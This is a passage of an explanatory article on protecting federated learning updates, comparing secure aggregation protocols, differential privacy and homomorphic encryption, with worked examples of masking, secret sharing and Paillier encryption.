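# Protecting federated learning updates without added noise: what encryption can prove and what it costs

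## What a federated update reveals and what a privacy proof can promise

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, that do not want to hand it over. The clients may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems, which Daly, Eichner and colleagues review in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024).

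Each client keeps its raw data but sends the server an update, which can reveal a good deal about the records behind it. Engineers have two broad remedies. They can encrypt or mask the updates so that the server learns only their exact sum, or they can add random noise so that the sum depends only slightly on any one person's data. People call both remedies "privacy", which causes much confusion because they protect against different things.

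A small example shows the difference. Three hospitals, North, East and West, want to know how many patients with a rare disease they have in total. North has 12, East has 7 and West has 23, so the total is 42. A model update is a list of thousands or millions of numbers instead of one, but the server combines updates in much the same way, by adding them.

### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current model, a vector of weights $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training records, then runs ordinary training on them. It computes the gradient (the direction in which the weights would have to move for the model's error to grow fastest), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this over one or more passes through its data. It returns its new weights, $w^k_{t+1}$. The server averages what comes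 back and gives more weight to clients with more records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records that the participating clients hold. McMahan and colleagues let each client take many steps between averages because communication was the bottleneck. They assumed that phones upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step.

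The same rule looks more useful for privacy once it is in terms of changes. Write $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ for the client's update. Since the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The numerator and denominator of that fraction are both sums over clients. The server needs only these two totals, not any individual $\Delta_k$, just as the hospitals need only the 42, not the 12.

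The server already knows the starting model and the training recipe, so the client's records are almost the only unknown in the calculation of $\Delta_k$, and the update therefore carries information about them. McMahan and colleagues described in a footnote a model whose input is a list of the words that occur in a text. A weight that belongs to one word changes only if that word occurs, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. They also noted that an update can never contain more information than the data, and argued that it will usually contain much less. That is true, but an update can stay within this limit and still reveal a great deal. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a briefing from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who saw only the updates from four different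 image models and recovered nearly perfect copies of the training pictures.

### Who might look

In plain federated averaging, the server sees the most because it receives every participating client's update in each round. Other clients see only the successive versions of the shared model, but each knows its own contribution, and they can pool what they know. This can expose other people's data. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) cites an attack by Hitaj and colleagues that reconstructed other participants' training data from the updates the group shared.

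Anyone who receives the finished model may also be able to recover training data from it, even without seeing an update or taking part in the training. The CDEI briefing includes images that Haim and colleagues extracted from the parameters of a trained classifier, and text that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, an early large language model. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) assumed that attackers have the model's parameters, since they can inspect a model stored on a phone.

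An observer's behaviour matters as much as its position. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. Daly and colleagues give the example of an intruder who can store and analyse all the data that reach a server but cannot deploy new code there. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. For example, a malicious server could tell North that three hospitals are taking part and then leave out the other two, so that the "total" is North's own count.

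A privacy proof that assumes honest-but-curious parties promises less than it seems to. Lindell (2017) warns in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, that a party who doesn't pick its random numbers randomly already falls outside the model, and that some natural protocols then break completely. Lindell thinks the assumption suits parties who essentially trust each other and want to ensure that no record of their input turns up elsewhere. Three hospitals with a contract between them may fit that description, but a technology company and the owners of a million phones fit it less well.

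Honest-but-curious parties can still collude by pooling what they saw. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, find that most protocols for hiding individual updates assume honest-but-curious behaviour but allow for the server colluding with some of the clients. The limit is commonly half of the clients, which means at most one in a group of three hospitals.

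### Input privacy

Input privacy is the guarantee that a computation reveals nothing about the inputs beyond its agreed result. Plain federated averaging lacks this guarantee because the server holds each update unencrypted and could run any of the known attacks on it. *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a companion to the CDEI briefing, starts from this problem.

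"Reveals nothing" is hard to define because an observer may already know something about the data, for instance that North is a small hospital and cannot have 500 cases, and no protocol can take that knowledge away. Cryptographers therefore compare a real protocol with an ideal world, an approach Lindell sets out. In the ideal world, the hospitals privately give their counts to a trusted clerk, who announces the total, 42, and forgets the rest, so the server learns only the total. A real protocol is secure if it reveals no more than the clerk would.

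To prove that, one defines a party's view as everything it sees during the real protocol: its own input, its own random choices and every message it received. The proof then gives a simulator, an efficient procedure that uses only the party's input and output to produce a fake view that nobody can tell from a real one. If a simulator exists, the party learned nothing from the messages beyond its input and output, because it could have produced such a view itself.

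The hospitals can do this with small numbers. Suppose each adds a secret random number to its count and keeps only the last three digits, and the three random numbers cancel out because they add up to a multiple of 1000. (Choosing such numbers without trusting anyone is the hard part of secure aggregation.) North draws 306 and sends 318. East draws 898 and sends 905. West draws 796 and sends 819. The server adds the three messages, gets 2042, and drops the leading digit to get the total count, 42.

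The simulator is given the total, 42, but not 12, 7 or 23. It picks two three-digit numbers at random, say 671 and 220, and chooses the third, 151, so that the last three digits of the sum are 042. The real triple and the fake one come from the same distribution, because every triple that adds up to 42 in this arithmetic is equally likely in both. So the server could have computed from the total anything it could compute from 318, 905 and 819.

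If the masks are truly random, this proof holds against unlimited computing power. There is nothing to crack, since the real view and the fake view do not differ. Elkordy and colleagues write the guarantee in the language of information theory, with $x_i$ for the clients' updates, $y_i$ for the protected messages and $z_T$ for everything that a colluding set of clients $T$ knows:

$$I\big(\{y_i\};\{x_i\}\,\big|\,\textstyle\sum_i x_i,\; z_T\big) = 0$$

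In words: once an observer knows the sum and whatever its accomplices know, the messages add zero bits about the individual updates.

Practical systems often settle for a weaker guarantee. Exchanging a fresh random mask for every weight of a large model takes a lot of communication, so designers stretch short keys into long masks or encrypt the updates under a public key. An attacker with unlimited time could then try every key, so the proof rests on computational indistinguishability. No efficient test can tell real views from fake ones with more than a negligible advantage over blind guessing, where negligible means shrinking faster than $1/p(n)$ for any polynomial $p$ as the security parameter $n$ (roughly, the key length) grows. The proof normally assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved for the problems in use. Elkordy and colleagues also apply their zero-bits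 equation to protocols based on homomorphic encryption, but this overstates the guarantee because only the computational version can hold for public-key encryption. Someone who records encrypted updates today can keep them until the underlying problem is solved, which matters for medical records because they stay sensitive for decades.

None of this limits what the total itself reveals. Suppose East and West pool their counts after the protocol has run. Their counts of 7 and 23 add up to 30, and the published total is 42, so they learn that North has 12 patients. They can do this without breaking the encryption or deviating from the protocol. The proof remains valid because the simulator for a coalition receives the coalition's inputs and the output, so it can also compute 42 − 30. East alone would learn only that the other two hospitals have 35 patients between them. If the total had been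 zero, anyone who read it would have known that all three counts were zero. Even a perfect input-privacy protocol permits these inferences, because the hospitals agreed to publish the total.

### Output privacy

Output privacy limits what the result reveals about any person, no matter who reads it or how carefully the parties computed it. In *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, NIST describes differential privacy (DP) as the strongest known form of output privacy. DP limits how much the published result could change if one person's data were absent.

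Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one entry. Abadi and colleagues use the standard definition. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta$$

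The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the pure $\varepsilon$ bound fails, and it should be less than one over the number of records.

The exact count fails this test for every $\varepsilon$. With a certain patient in North's records, the result is 42 with probability 1, and without that patient it is 42 with probability 0. The inequality would hold only with $\delta = 1$, which guarantees nothing. Any procedure that returns one fixed answer for each dataset fails in the same way unless the answer never depends on the data, so some randomness is needed.

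The usual source is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds a draw from a bell curve to the true answer:

$$M(d) = f(d) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, S_f^2\sigma^2)$$

The sensitivity $S_f$ is the most that one entry can change the answer $f$. For a count of patients, it is 1. A noise level of $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is sufficient for $\varepsilon$ below 1. With $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, $\sigma$ is about 4.8, so the hospitals would publish 42 give or take about 5. East and West can still subtract their 30, but the result is a noisy 12 that cannot settle whether a particular patient of North's is in the count.

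What does $\varepsilon = 1$ buy that patient? Since $e^1$ is about 2.7, no published result is more than 2.7 times as likely with the patient in the data as without (leaving $\delta$ aside). *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a limit on an observer who looks at the result and guesses whether the person is there. If $P_{FA}$ is the rate of false alarms and $P_{MD}$ the rate of misses, then

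$$e^{\varepsilon}P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta$$

and the same holds with the two rates exchanged. An observer who tolerates false alarms 5 percent of the time will, at $\varepsilon = 1$, spot a patient who is present at most about 14 percent of the time. Pure guessing would manage 5. An observer who starts from even odds can end up at most 73 percent sure. That is a real limit, though hardly invisibility, and it loosens fast. Daly and colleagues report values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty of Google's keyboard language models. At the upper end $e^{\varepsilon}$ is roughly 880,000, and the inequality alone rules out very little, even if the actual leakage is far smaller.

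Two properties set this guarantee apart from the cryptographic one. First, it does not weaken when the observer knows more. Abadi and colleagues allow an adversary who controls all the training data except the one record being protected, an extreme version of East and West's position. Second, *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), a study of how tight such bounds are, notes that no further computation on the published number can undo the protection.

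A count has an obvious sensitivity, but a gradient does not, since one strange record can produce an arbitrarily large one. Abadi and colleagues therefore clip. They compute the gradient $g$ for each record separately and replace it by

$$\frac{g}{\max(1,\; \lVert g\rVert_2 / C)}$$

which leaves a gradient of length up to $C$ alone and shrinks a longer one to length $C$. No record can now move the sum by more than $C$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each coordinate covers it. Clipping costs something even before the noise arrives, because the unusual records are the ones it shrinks.

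Training repeats this thousands of times, and every round adds to the privacy loss. The simplest accounting sums the losses. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025), a paper on alternative noise distributions, gives the rule that two runs at $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ total $(2\varepsilon,2\delta)$. Tighter accounting can prove a much smaller total for the same noise. For 10,000 steps that each sampled 1 percent of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Abadi and colleagues proved a total $\varepsilon$ of about 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

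The definition also leaves open whose absence must be hidden. Abadi and colleagues protected a single training example. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) applied DP to federated averaging and protected everything a user had contributed. The hospitals must likewise choose between hiding a patient and hiding a whole hospital. To hide a hospital, they could cap each count at 50, but the noise would then need a standard deviation of about 240, far larger than a total of 42. With ten thousand hospitals of 14 patients each, the same noise would be under 0.2 percent of the total. The 2017 paper similarly found that, with enough users, language models lost negligible accuracy but took more computation to train.

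Neither input privacy nor output privacy implies the other. If the hospitals send their bare counts to a clerk who adds noise and publishes 45, the inequality limits what readers can learn from the 45, but the clerk still sees each hospital's count. The keyboard models' formal guarantees likewise depend on the server adding its noise honestly. A system can have both properties, and NIST holds that a complete one must, but having both requires someone to add noise.

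Many designers would prefer not to add noise, because noise reduces accuracy and an exact sum does not. Their methods mask, encrypt or scramble what the clients send and leave the result unchanged. The exact count of 42 has already failed the DP inequality, but a model trained on thousands of clients is more complex than a count and might obscure each client's contribution. Training also samples clients and records at random. So which of the two guarantees does a method without added noise provide?

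## The case for masking each update and revealing only the sum

Masking provides input privacy but no output privacy. Its advocates think federated learning needs input privacy most, because a company that gathers ten thousand readable updates to compute two totals collects far more than it uses. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues made this argument for a phone keyboard in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). A server that receives only the sum learns that somebody in a randomly chosen group typed a word, but not who.

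Masking also preserves accuracy. The masks cancel exactly, so the server gets the same total it would have had without them, apart from rounding. Rounding is needed because an update is a list of fractions, while masking works on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed modulus, as the hospitals' counts wrapped around at 1000. Each client therefore multiplies its values by an agreed factor and rounds them. The modulus must also be large enough to hold the sum. If 1,024 clients each hold 16-bit numbers, the total can need 26 bits, so each client must send every entry as 26 bits.

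In practice, the rounding has little effect on accuracy. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) found the loss negligible with a modulus of $2^{32}$ or more, and its five image and text models reached the same accuracy over 30 rounds with and without protection. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) trained a classifier on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier was right 82.85 percent of the time after 50 unprotected rounds and 82.38 percent after 10 protected ones.

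### Masks that cancel in pairs

The hospital example left open who would choose random numbers that cancel out. Bonawitz and colleagues let every pair of clients agree on one mask. The client with the lower number adds it and the other subtracts it. Write $x_u$ for client $u$'s input, $s_{u,v}$ for the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share, and $R$ for the modulus. Client $u$ then sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

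Take three clients with inputs 5, 7 and 9, and let $R$ be 100, so that only the last two digits count. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 20, clients 1 and 3 share 41, and clients 2 and 3 share 66. Their messages are

$$y_1 = 5 + 20 + 41 = 66$$
$$y_2 = 7 - 20 + 66 = 53$$
$$y_3 = 9 - 41 - 66 = -98 \equiv 2$$

The server adds 66, 53 and 2 to get 121 and keeps the last two digits, 21, which is the sum of 5, 7 and 9. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. The server can learn nothing else about the inputs from the three messages. Inputs of 0, 0 and 21 would have produced the same messages with masks of 10, 56 and 63, and for any other inputs that add up to 21, some set of masks would also produce them.

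A thousand clients form about half a million pairs, so each pair agrees on a short seed instead of a full-length mask. In Diffie–Hellman key agreement, each client draws a private key $a$ and publishes $g^a$, where $g$ is a fixed element of a suitable mathematical group. A second client does the same with $b$. Each raises the other's public value to its own private key, so both get $g^{ab}$. Phones usually cannot contact each other directly, so the server passes the public keys along. It therefore sees $g^a$ and $g^b$, but the proof assumes that nobody who sees only these values can tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element of the group. The two clients hash $g^{ab}$ into a seed, and a pseudorandom generator expands the seed into a mask of any length.

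### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection. Suppose client 3 drops out after the key agreement but before it sends its masked input of 2. The server adds 66 and 53 and gets 119, which is 19 modulo 100, although the two remaining inputs add up to 12. The extra 7 comes from the masks that client 3 would have subtracted, since 41 + 66 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they shared with client 3. But client 2 might drop out before answering, which would require another round of recovery, and there could be as many rounds as there are clients. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a similar masking protocol, which Ács and Castelluccia published for electricity meters in 2011, could not continue if anyone dropped out during recovery.

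They avoided this by having each client split its private key among the others before it sends any data. The split uses Shamir's secret sharing, which turns a number into $n$ shares so that any $t$ of them restore it and $t-1$ of them reveal nothing. For $t = 2$, the secret is the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each client receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. The actual scheme does this in wrap-around arithmetic. The server can now rebuild client 3's private key from the shares that clients 1 and 2 hold, combine it with their public keys, and regenerate 41 and 66. It subtracts their sum, 107, from 19 and gets −88, which wraps around to 12.

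This repair creates a new problem if client 3 only had a slow connection and its message arrives just after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server then holds 2, 41 and 66, adds them to get 109, and can read client 3's input, which is 9. This could happen by accident, but a dishonest server could also cause it by declaring a punctual client lost.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give every client a second mask that it shares with nobody. The client generates this mask from its own seed, $b_u$, and splits that seed among the other clients too. If the second masks are 30, 15 and 58, the three messages change from 66, 53 and 2 to 96, 68 and 60. Before the server can unmask the total, it has to sort the clients into those whose messages arrived and those it counts as lost. The other clients then hand over their shares of the second mask's seed for each client whose message arrived, and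 their shares of the private key for each lost client. An honest client never hands over both kinds of share for the same client.

If client 3 drops out now, the server starts from 96 + 68 = 164, which is 64 modulo 100. It subtracts the second masks of clients 1 and 2, which total 45, and the orphaned pairwise masks, which total 107, and again gets 12. Client 3's late message, 60, no longer reveals its update. The server can add 107 to get 67, but that is the update, 9, plus client 3's second mask, 58, which the server has no way to learn.

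A full run takes four exchanges with the server. The clients first publish their keys, then distribute encrypted shares through the server, then send their masked updates, and finally return the shares that the server needs for unmasking. A version designed to protect against malicious servers adds a fifth exchange, in which the clients sign the list of those who sent updates and check that everyone received the same list.

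### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers an honest-but-curious coalition $C$ of the server and fewer than $t$ clients. Let $x_C$ be the coalition's own inputs, and $U_3$ the set of clients whose masked updates arrived. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a simulator exists with

$$\text{REAL}_C \;\approx_c\; \text{SIM}_C(x_C,\, z), \qquad z = \sum_{u \in U_3 \setminus C} x_u$$

Here $\text{REAL}_C$ is the coalition's view of a real run, and $\approx_c$ means computationally indistinguishable. The simulator gets only the coalition's inputs and the total of everyone else's. If fewer than $t$ masked updates arrive, the simulator does not get the total either, so the coalition learns nothing about the others. The proof replaces the agreed keys, the encrypted shares and the stretched masks with random ones, one at a time, until the messages are random except that they have the right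 sum. Detecting any of these replacements would require breaking the key agreement, the encryption or the pseudorandom generator.

Clients who collude without the server learn nothing about the other updates, whatever the value of $t$, even with unlimited computing power. They later receive the next model, but that step is outside the protocol.

A malicious server requires a higher threshold. It could tell half the clients that client 3 delivered and the other half that client 3 dropped out, in the hope of collecting both kinds of share. With $n$ clients, of whom $n_C$ collude, the condition in the theorem is

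$$2t > n + n_C$$

This comes from the signed lists. A client hands over shares only after seeing $t$ signatures on the same list, so two different lists would need $2t$ signatures. Colluding clients may sign both lists but honest clients sign only one, so at most $2n_C + (n - n_C) = n + n_C$ signatures are available. If $2t$ is larger than that, the server cannot collect enough signatures for two different lists.

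With 1,000 clients and no collusion, $t = 501$ is enough. The protocol can then tolerate 499 dropouts, and the sum always includes at least 501 clients. To withstand a malicious server with up to 333 accomplices, $t$ must rise to 667. Only 333 clients may then drop out, and the sum still includes at least 334 honest clients. With only three hospitals, a malicious server with one accomplice forces $t = 3$, so no hospital may drop out. The sum hides each honest hospital's update from outsiders and from the coalition, but the coalition can learn the total of the two honest updates.

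The theorem covers only secrecy. A client can still send false numbers, such as double its real values, and the masks will hide that too. Because the sum itself stays exposed, Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that some applications would also need differential privacy.

### What the first version cost

Bonawitz and colleagues aimed to send at most twice as much data as an unprotected system would, and they succeeded. With 1,024 clients and a million 16-bit entries per update, a client sends and receives 1.73 times the size of its raw update. Most of the excess comes from widening each entry from 16 to 26 bits, a factor of 1.63, to make room for the sum. Keys and shares account for the rest. Over a real network, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries each, a run took the server 28 seconds and each client exchanged 1.15 megabytes.

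Client dropouts greatly increased the server's computing time. In a single-threaded prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server computed for 4.9 seconds when every client stayed, 181 seconds when 10 percent dropped out, and 414 seconds when 30 percent did. For each lost client, the server has to regenerate the masks that client shared with every remaining client. With 100 clients lost and 900 remaining, that makes 90,000 masks of 100,000 entries each. Each client computed for only 1.7 seconds.

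Two lines of work reduced this overhead. In 2020 Bell and colleagues let each client share masks with only a small random set of neighbours, so that traffic through the server no longer grew with the square of the number of clients. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2022) has each client draw its own mask and give every other client a coded piece of it. Once the masked updates are in, the clients still online add up the pieces they hold from clients whose updates arrived. The server decodes the total mask from these sums in one step, without recovering anyone's seed. According to Mehmood and colleagues, the server's computation grows with the model size times the square of the number of clients in the 2017 protocol, and with the model size times the logarithm of that number in LightSecAgg. In exchange, LightSecAgg clients must send more data beforehand, because the pieces of a mask take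 up far more bandwidth than shares of a short seed. They must also stay online until the unmasking, as in the 2017 protocol.

### Handing the keys to a committee

Requiring clients to stay online is a serious demand. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that check in with the server at a rate of ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes more than 15 minutes, and by then the first may have gone offline. Clients face this wait in any protocol that requires them to find partners for their masks first.

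Flamingo, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, avoids repeating the set-up for every round of training. A small random committee of clients, the decryptors, holds the key material and helps the server remove the masks over many rounds. The other clients need to send only one message per round. According to Bell-Clark and colleagues, the server needed about 2.5 seconds of computation for 1,000 clients. But the protocol fixes in advance which clients belong to which round, many of them have to be online for their round, and every client needs a public key in a directory that the others trust. These requirements suit a stable group of devices better than phones that join whenever they happen to be charging.

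Two protocols from 2024 went further. In OPA, by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, each client sends the server a single message containing its masked update and encrypted shares, meant for a committee, of the short seed behind the mask. Each committee member also sends one message per round, keeps nothing afterwards, and can be replaced in the next round. This works because the generator that expands seeds into masks is nearly additive. For example, the mask for seed 3 plus the mask for seed 4 equals the mask for seed 7, apart from a rounding error of at most 1 per entry, which the encoding absorbs. The committee members can therefore add up their shares of all the seeds, and the server reconstructs the sum of the seeds and generates the total mask from it without learning any individual seed.

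In Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's test with 1,000 clients, the OPA server took 0.31 seconds, compared with 71.3 seconds under the 2017 protocol, and a client took 39 milliseconds instead of 5.7 seconds. Each client contributed only a single number, so the test is relevant to computing a statistic but is weak evidence about training a model. With 1,000 numbers per client, the server was still much faster than in earlier protocols, but clients performed better under Flamingo when there were few clients. For an update of 50,000 entries, an OPA client sends 2.36 megabytes. The tests used a committee of 50 members, of whom fewer than a third in total can be corrupt or absent. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou chose 50 on the assumption that 1 percent of all clients are corrupt and 1 percent of the committee drops out.

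Willow also needs only one message from each client, which can send it at any time during the collection without knowing who else is taking part. The client encrypts its update under a fresh key, then encrypts that key so that only a committee can decrypt it. The server adds up the encrypted updates, which gives the sum of the updates encrypted under the sum of the keys, and separately adds up the encrypted keys. When the collection closes, the committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which is short however large the model is, and the server uses it to decrypt the sum of the updates.

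The committee members each hold a share of the long-term decryption key. They must be present before the collection to create the key and again afterwards to use it, and a majority must be honest. To guard against a malicious server, Willow adds verifiers, who may also be committee members, to check that the server has counted each client at most once. Bell-Clark and colleagues assumed 100 decryptors. For an update with 100,000 entries, each client uploads 494 kilobytes. The client also takes up to 1.8 seconds to prove that it formed its key correctly, though it can prepare this proof before it has any data. The server takes up to 407 milliseconds to check the proof, which is more than a hundred times the server time per client that Flamingo needs. Bell-Clark and colleagues reply that the checks can run in parallel and that, at 2024 cloud prices, the computing for a million clients would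 cost under 50 cents. That price excludes network traffic, and each client uploads 38 megabytes when the update has ten million entries.

The combined work of Willow's verifiers grew in proportion to the number of clients. At 407 milliseconds per proof, checking 8 million contributions would take about 900 processor-hours. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces these separate checks with a single proof that the server extends as contributions arrive. For 8 million clients, the finished proof is under 60 kilobytes, and a committee member can check it in less than a second. The server also needs to keep only 4 bytes per client instead of 1.5 kilobytes. As in Willow, clients may leave after sending one message, and the decryptors hold the key. The paper also identifies and closes a gap in Willow's security proof, where the requirements on the clients' proofs were too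 weak.

These gains come with a change in whom the clients have to trust. In the 2017 protocol, the server can read one person's update only if hundreds of a thousand clients collude with it. In Willow, about fifty corrupt decryptors would be enough, even if millions of people contributed. Choosing the decryptors at random makes that many corrupt ones unlikely, as long as few devices are corrupt overall.

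### Letting the committee do the adding

DisAgg, the 2026 protocol by Mehmood and colleagues at Samsung and the Greek research institute CERTH-ITI, gives the committee more to do. Each client splits its update into shares, one for each member of a committee of Aggregators, instead of masking it. Each Aggregator adds up the shares it receives from all clients and sends the result to the server. The server can reconstruct the total once it has enough of these partial results, with no masks to remove or keys to recover. Ordinary clients can leave after uploading, but the Aggregators, who contribute no update of their own in that round, have to stay until the shares are in.

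With 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries each, a round took 65 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for OPA. Mehmood and colleagues timed the computation on a single machine and estimated the transfer times from assumed 5G speeds. Most of the savings came from the server, which computed for 9 seconds instead of 211. But an Aggregator computed for 19 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for an OPA committee member.

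The larger burden on Aggregators is the download. With a million clients and a million entries, each Aggregator would receive more than 12 gigabytes per round in the fastest configuration, compared with about 32 megabytes for an OPA committee member. A larger committee reduces this to 269 megabytes and still leaves DisAgg three times as fast as OPA, but few phone owners would want to download even that much. DisAgg was slower than OPA when a tenth of the clients were on 3G and the server waited for them. When the server left those clients out, DisAgg was faster and the sum of the remaining updates was still exact, but accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points lower after 30 rounds.

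Mehmood and colleagues describe their scheme as information-theoretically secure, and it is against colluding Aggregators, who learn nothing from a limited number of shares however long they compute. Against a server that stores the traffic, the protection is computational, as in 2017, because every share passes through the server encrypted under a Diffie–Hellman key. Their threat model also assumes an honest-but-curious server.

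### Perfect secrecy, if everyone turns up

*Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Jaramillo-Velez, Rajput and colleagues, 2025) makes the guarantee unconditional by returning to the basic pairwise scheme without stretched seeds. Each pair of clients exchanges a full-length mask of truly random numbers. The scheme also replaces whole numbers with positions on a circle, because a mask hides a value perfectly only if every result is equally likely, and no such even distribution exists over all the real numbers. Each client scales its weights down and treats each one as a position on a circle of circumference 1, where 0.7 plus 0.6 comes to 0.3. Adding a uniformly random mask makes every position equally likely, whatever the original weight. The masks cancel as before, and the scaling factor ensures that the total fits into one turn.

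Their theorem states that the messages carry zero bits of information about any client's update. This cannot be right as written, because the messages add up to the total, which depends on each update. The masks instead guarantee that the messages carry zero bits beyond the sum, which is the version Elkordy and colleagues use. This guarantee holds only if the server cannot read the links on which the clients exchange their masks. If those links rely on ordinary encryption, the guarantee becomes computational again.

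All participants must be present in every round, because without shares the server cannot correct for a dropout. In the worked example, it would be left with 19. Traffic is also heavy, since the number of values each client sends per round is the number of model weights multiplied by the number of clients. Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues therefore have banks and hospitals in mind, and they tested groups of 5 to 30.

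In those tests the circle reproduced the unprotected model exactly, while whole-number arithmetic did not always do so. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 30 clients reached 71.0 percent accuracy both without protection and on the circle, and 70.1 percent with a modulus of $2^{31}-1$. The runs varied by several points, so this difference means little. But the cosine similarity between the whole-number model and the unprotected one, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, was only 0.87, and it fell to 0.45 with a modulus of $2^{15}-1$. A modulus of $2^{31}-1$ is only just below the size that Mehmood and colleagues found harmless, so the choice of scale probably matters as much as the modulus. "Exact up to rounding" is a fair description of masking if the modulus and scale leave enough room for the numbers.

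### One message from an Android phone

Google had deployed two generations of secure aggregation by 2026, but the need for phones to stay online through several rounds limited their use. In May 2026, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) announced a system in which each phone sends one message. Its first user is SafetyCore, a service on phones with Android 9 or later that supports features that warn people about unwanted content. SafetyCore's classifiers run on the phone, and Google wants to know how often they are right without seeing the messages or pictures that trigger them.

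The design resembles Willow's. Each phone encrypts its numbers so that the server can add up the ciphertexts and the keys together, and small committees of phones hold the hints that unlock the total. A phone serves on a committee only occasionally, when it is available. The server does its part inside a trusted execution environment, so outsiders can check that it is running the published program. If someone breaks the hardware protection, as researchers regularly do, the individual contributions are still encrypted.

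SafetyCore uses the sums for analytics rather than to train a model. The phones report figures on how well existing classifiers perform. The announcement is partly in the future tense and gives no costs, number of participating phones or privacy budget. It does show that a large operator, Google, now considers one-message aggregation practical on ordinary phones. However, the total that the committees' hints unlock is not the exact sum, because it already contains differential privacy noise.

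## The case for computing on encrypted updates

Some forms of encryption let a server add numbers it cannot read. Each client encrypts its update under a public key, the server combines the ciphertexts into an encryption of the sum, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the result. In the hospital example, the server would receive three ciphertexts, combine them into an encryption of 42, and send that back to the hospitals. Unlike a server that removes masks, this server does not learn the total.

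In *FedML-HE* (2023), Jin, Yao and colleagues argue for computing on encrypted updates. Clients do not have to agree on masks, so a client that drops out leaves no unmatched mask behind. Nobody adds noise, so the model should be as accurate as an unprotected one. But in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025), Gu, Yao and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption can multiply traffic by 10 to 100 and computation by similar factors.

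The comparison with masking is out of date, because Jin and colleagues had in mind the 2017 protocol and LightSecAgg rather than newer one-message protocols such as Willow, which itself relies on encryption that supports addition.

### Adding by multiplying

Paillier encryption, from 1999, is the easiest scheme to follow by hand. The owner of the key picks two secret primes and publishes their product $n$. With the primes 3 and 5, $n$ is 15. The scheme also uses a public number $g = n + 1$, here 16. To encrypt a number $m$, a client draws a random $r$ that shares no factor with $n$ and computes

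$$c = g^m \cdot r^n \bmod n^2$$

Suppose one client holds 2 and draws $r = 2$, and another holds 3 and draws $r = 4$. All arithmetic wraps around at $15^2 = 225$:

$$16^2 \cdot 2^{15} \equiv 31 \cdot 143 \equiv 158$$
$$16^3 \cdot 4^{15} \equiv 46 \cdot 199 \equiv 154$$

The server multiplies 158 by 154 and gets 24,332, which is 32 modulo 225. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so $16^2 \cdot 16^3 = 16^5$, and the two random parts combine into $8^{15}$. So 32 is what a client would have sent if it had encrypted 5 with $r = 8$.

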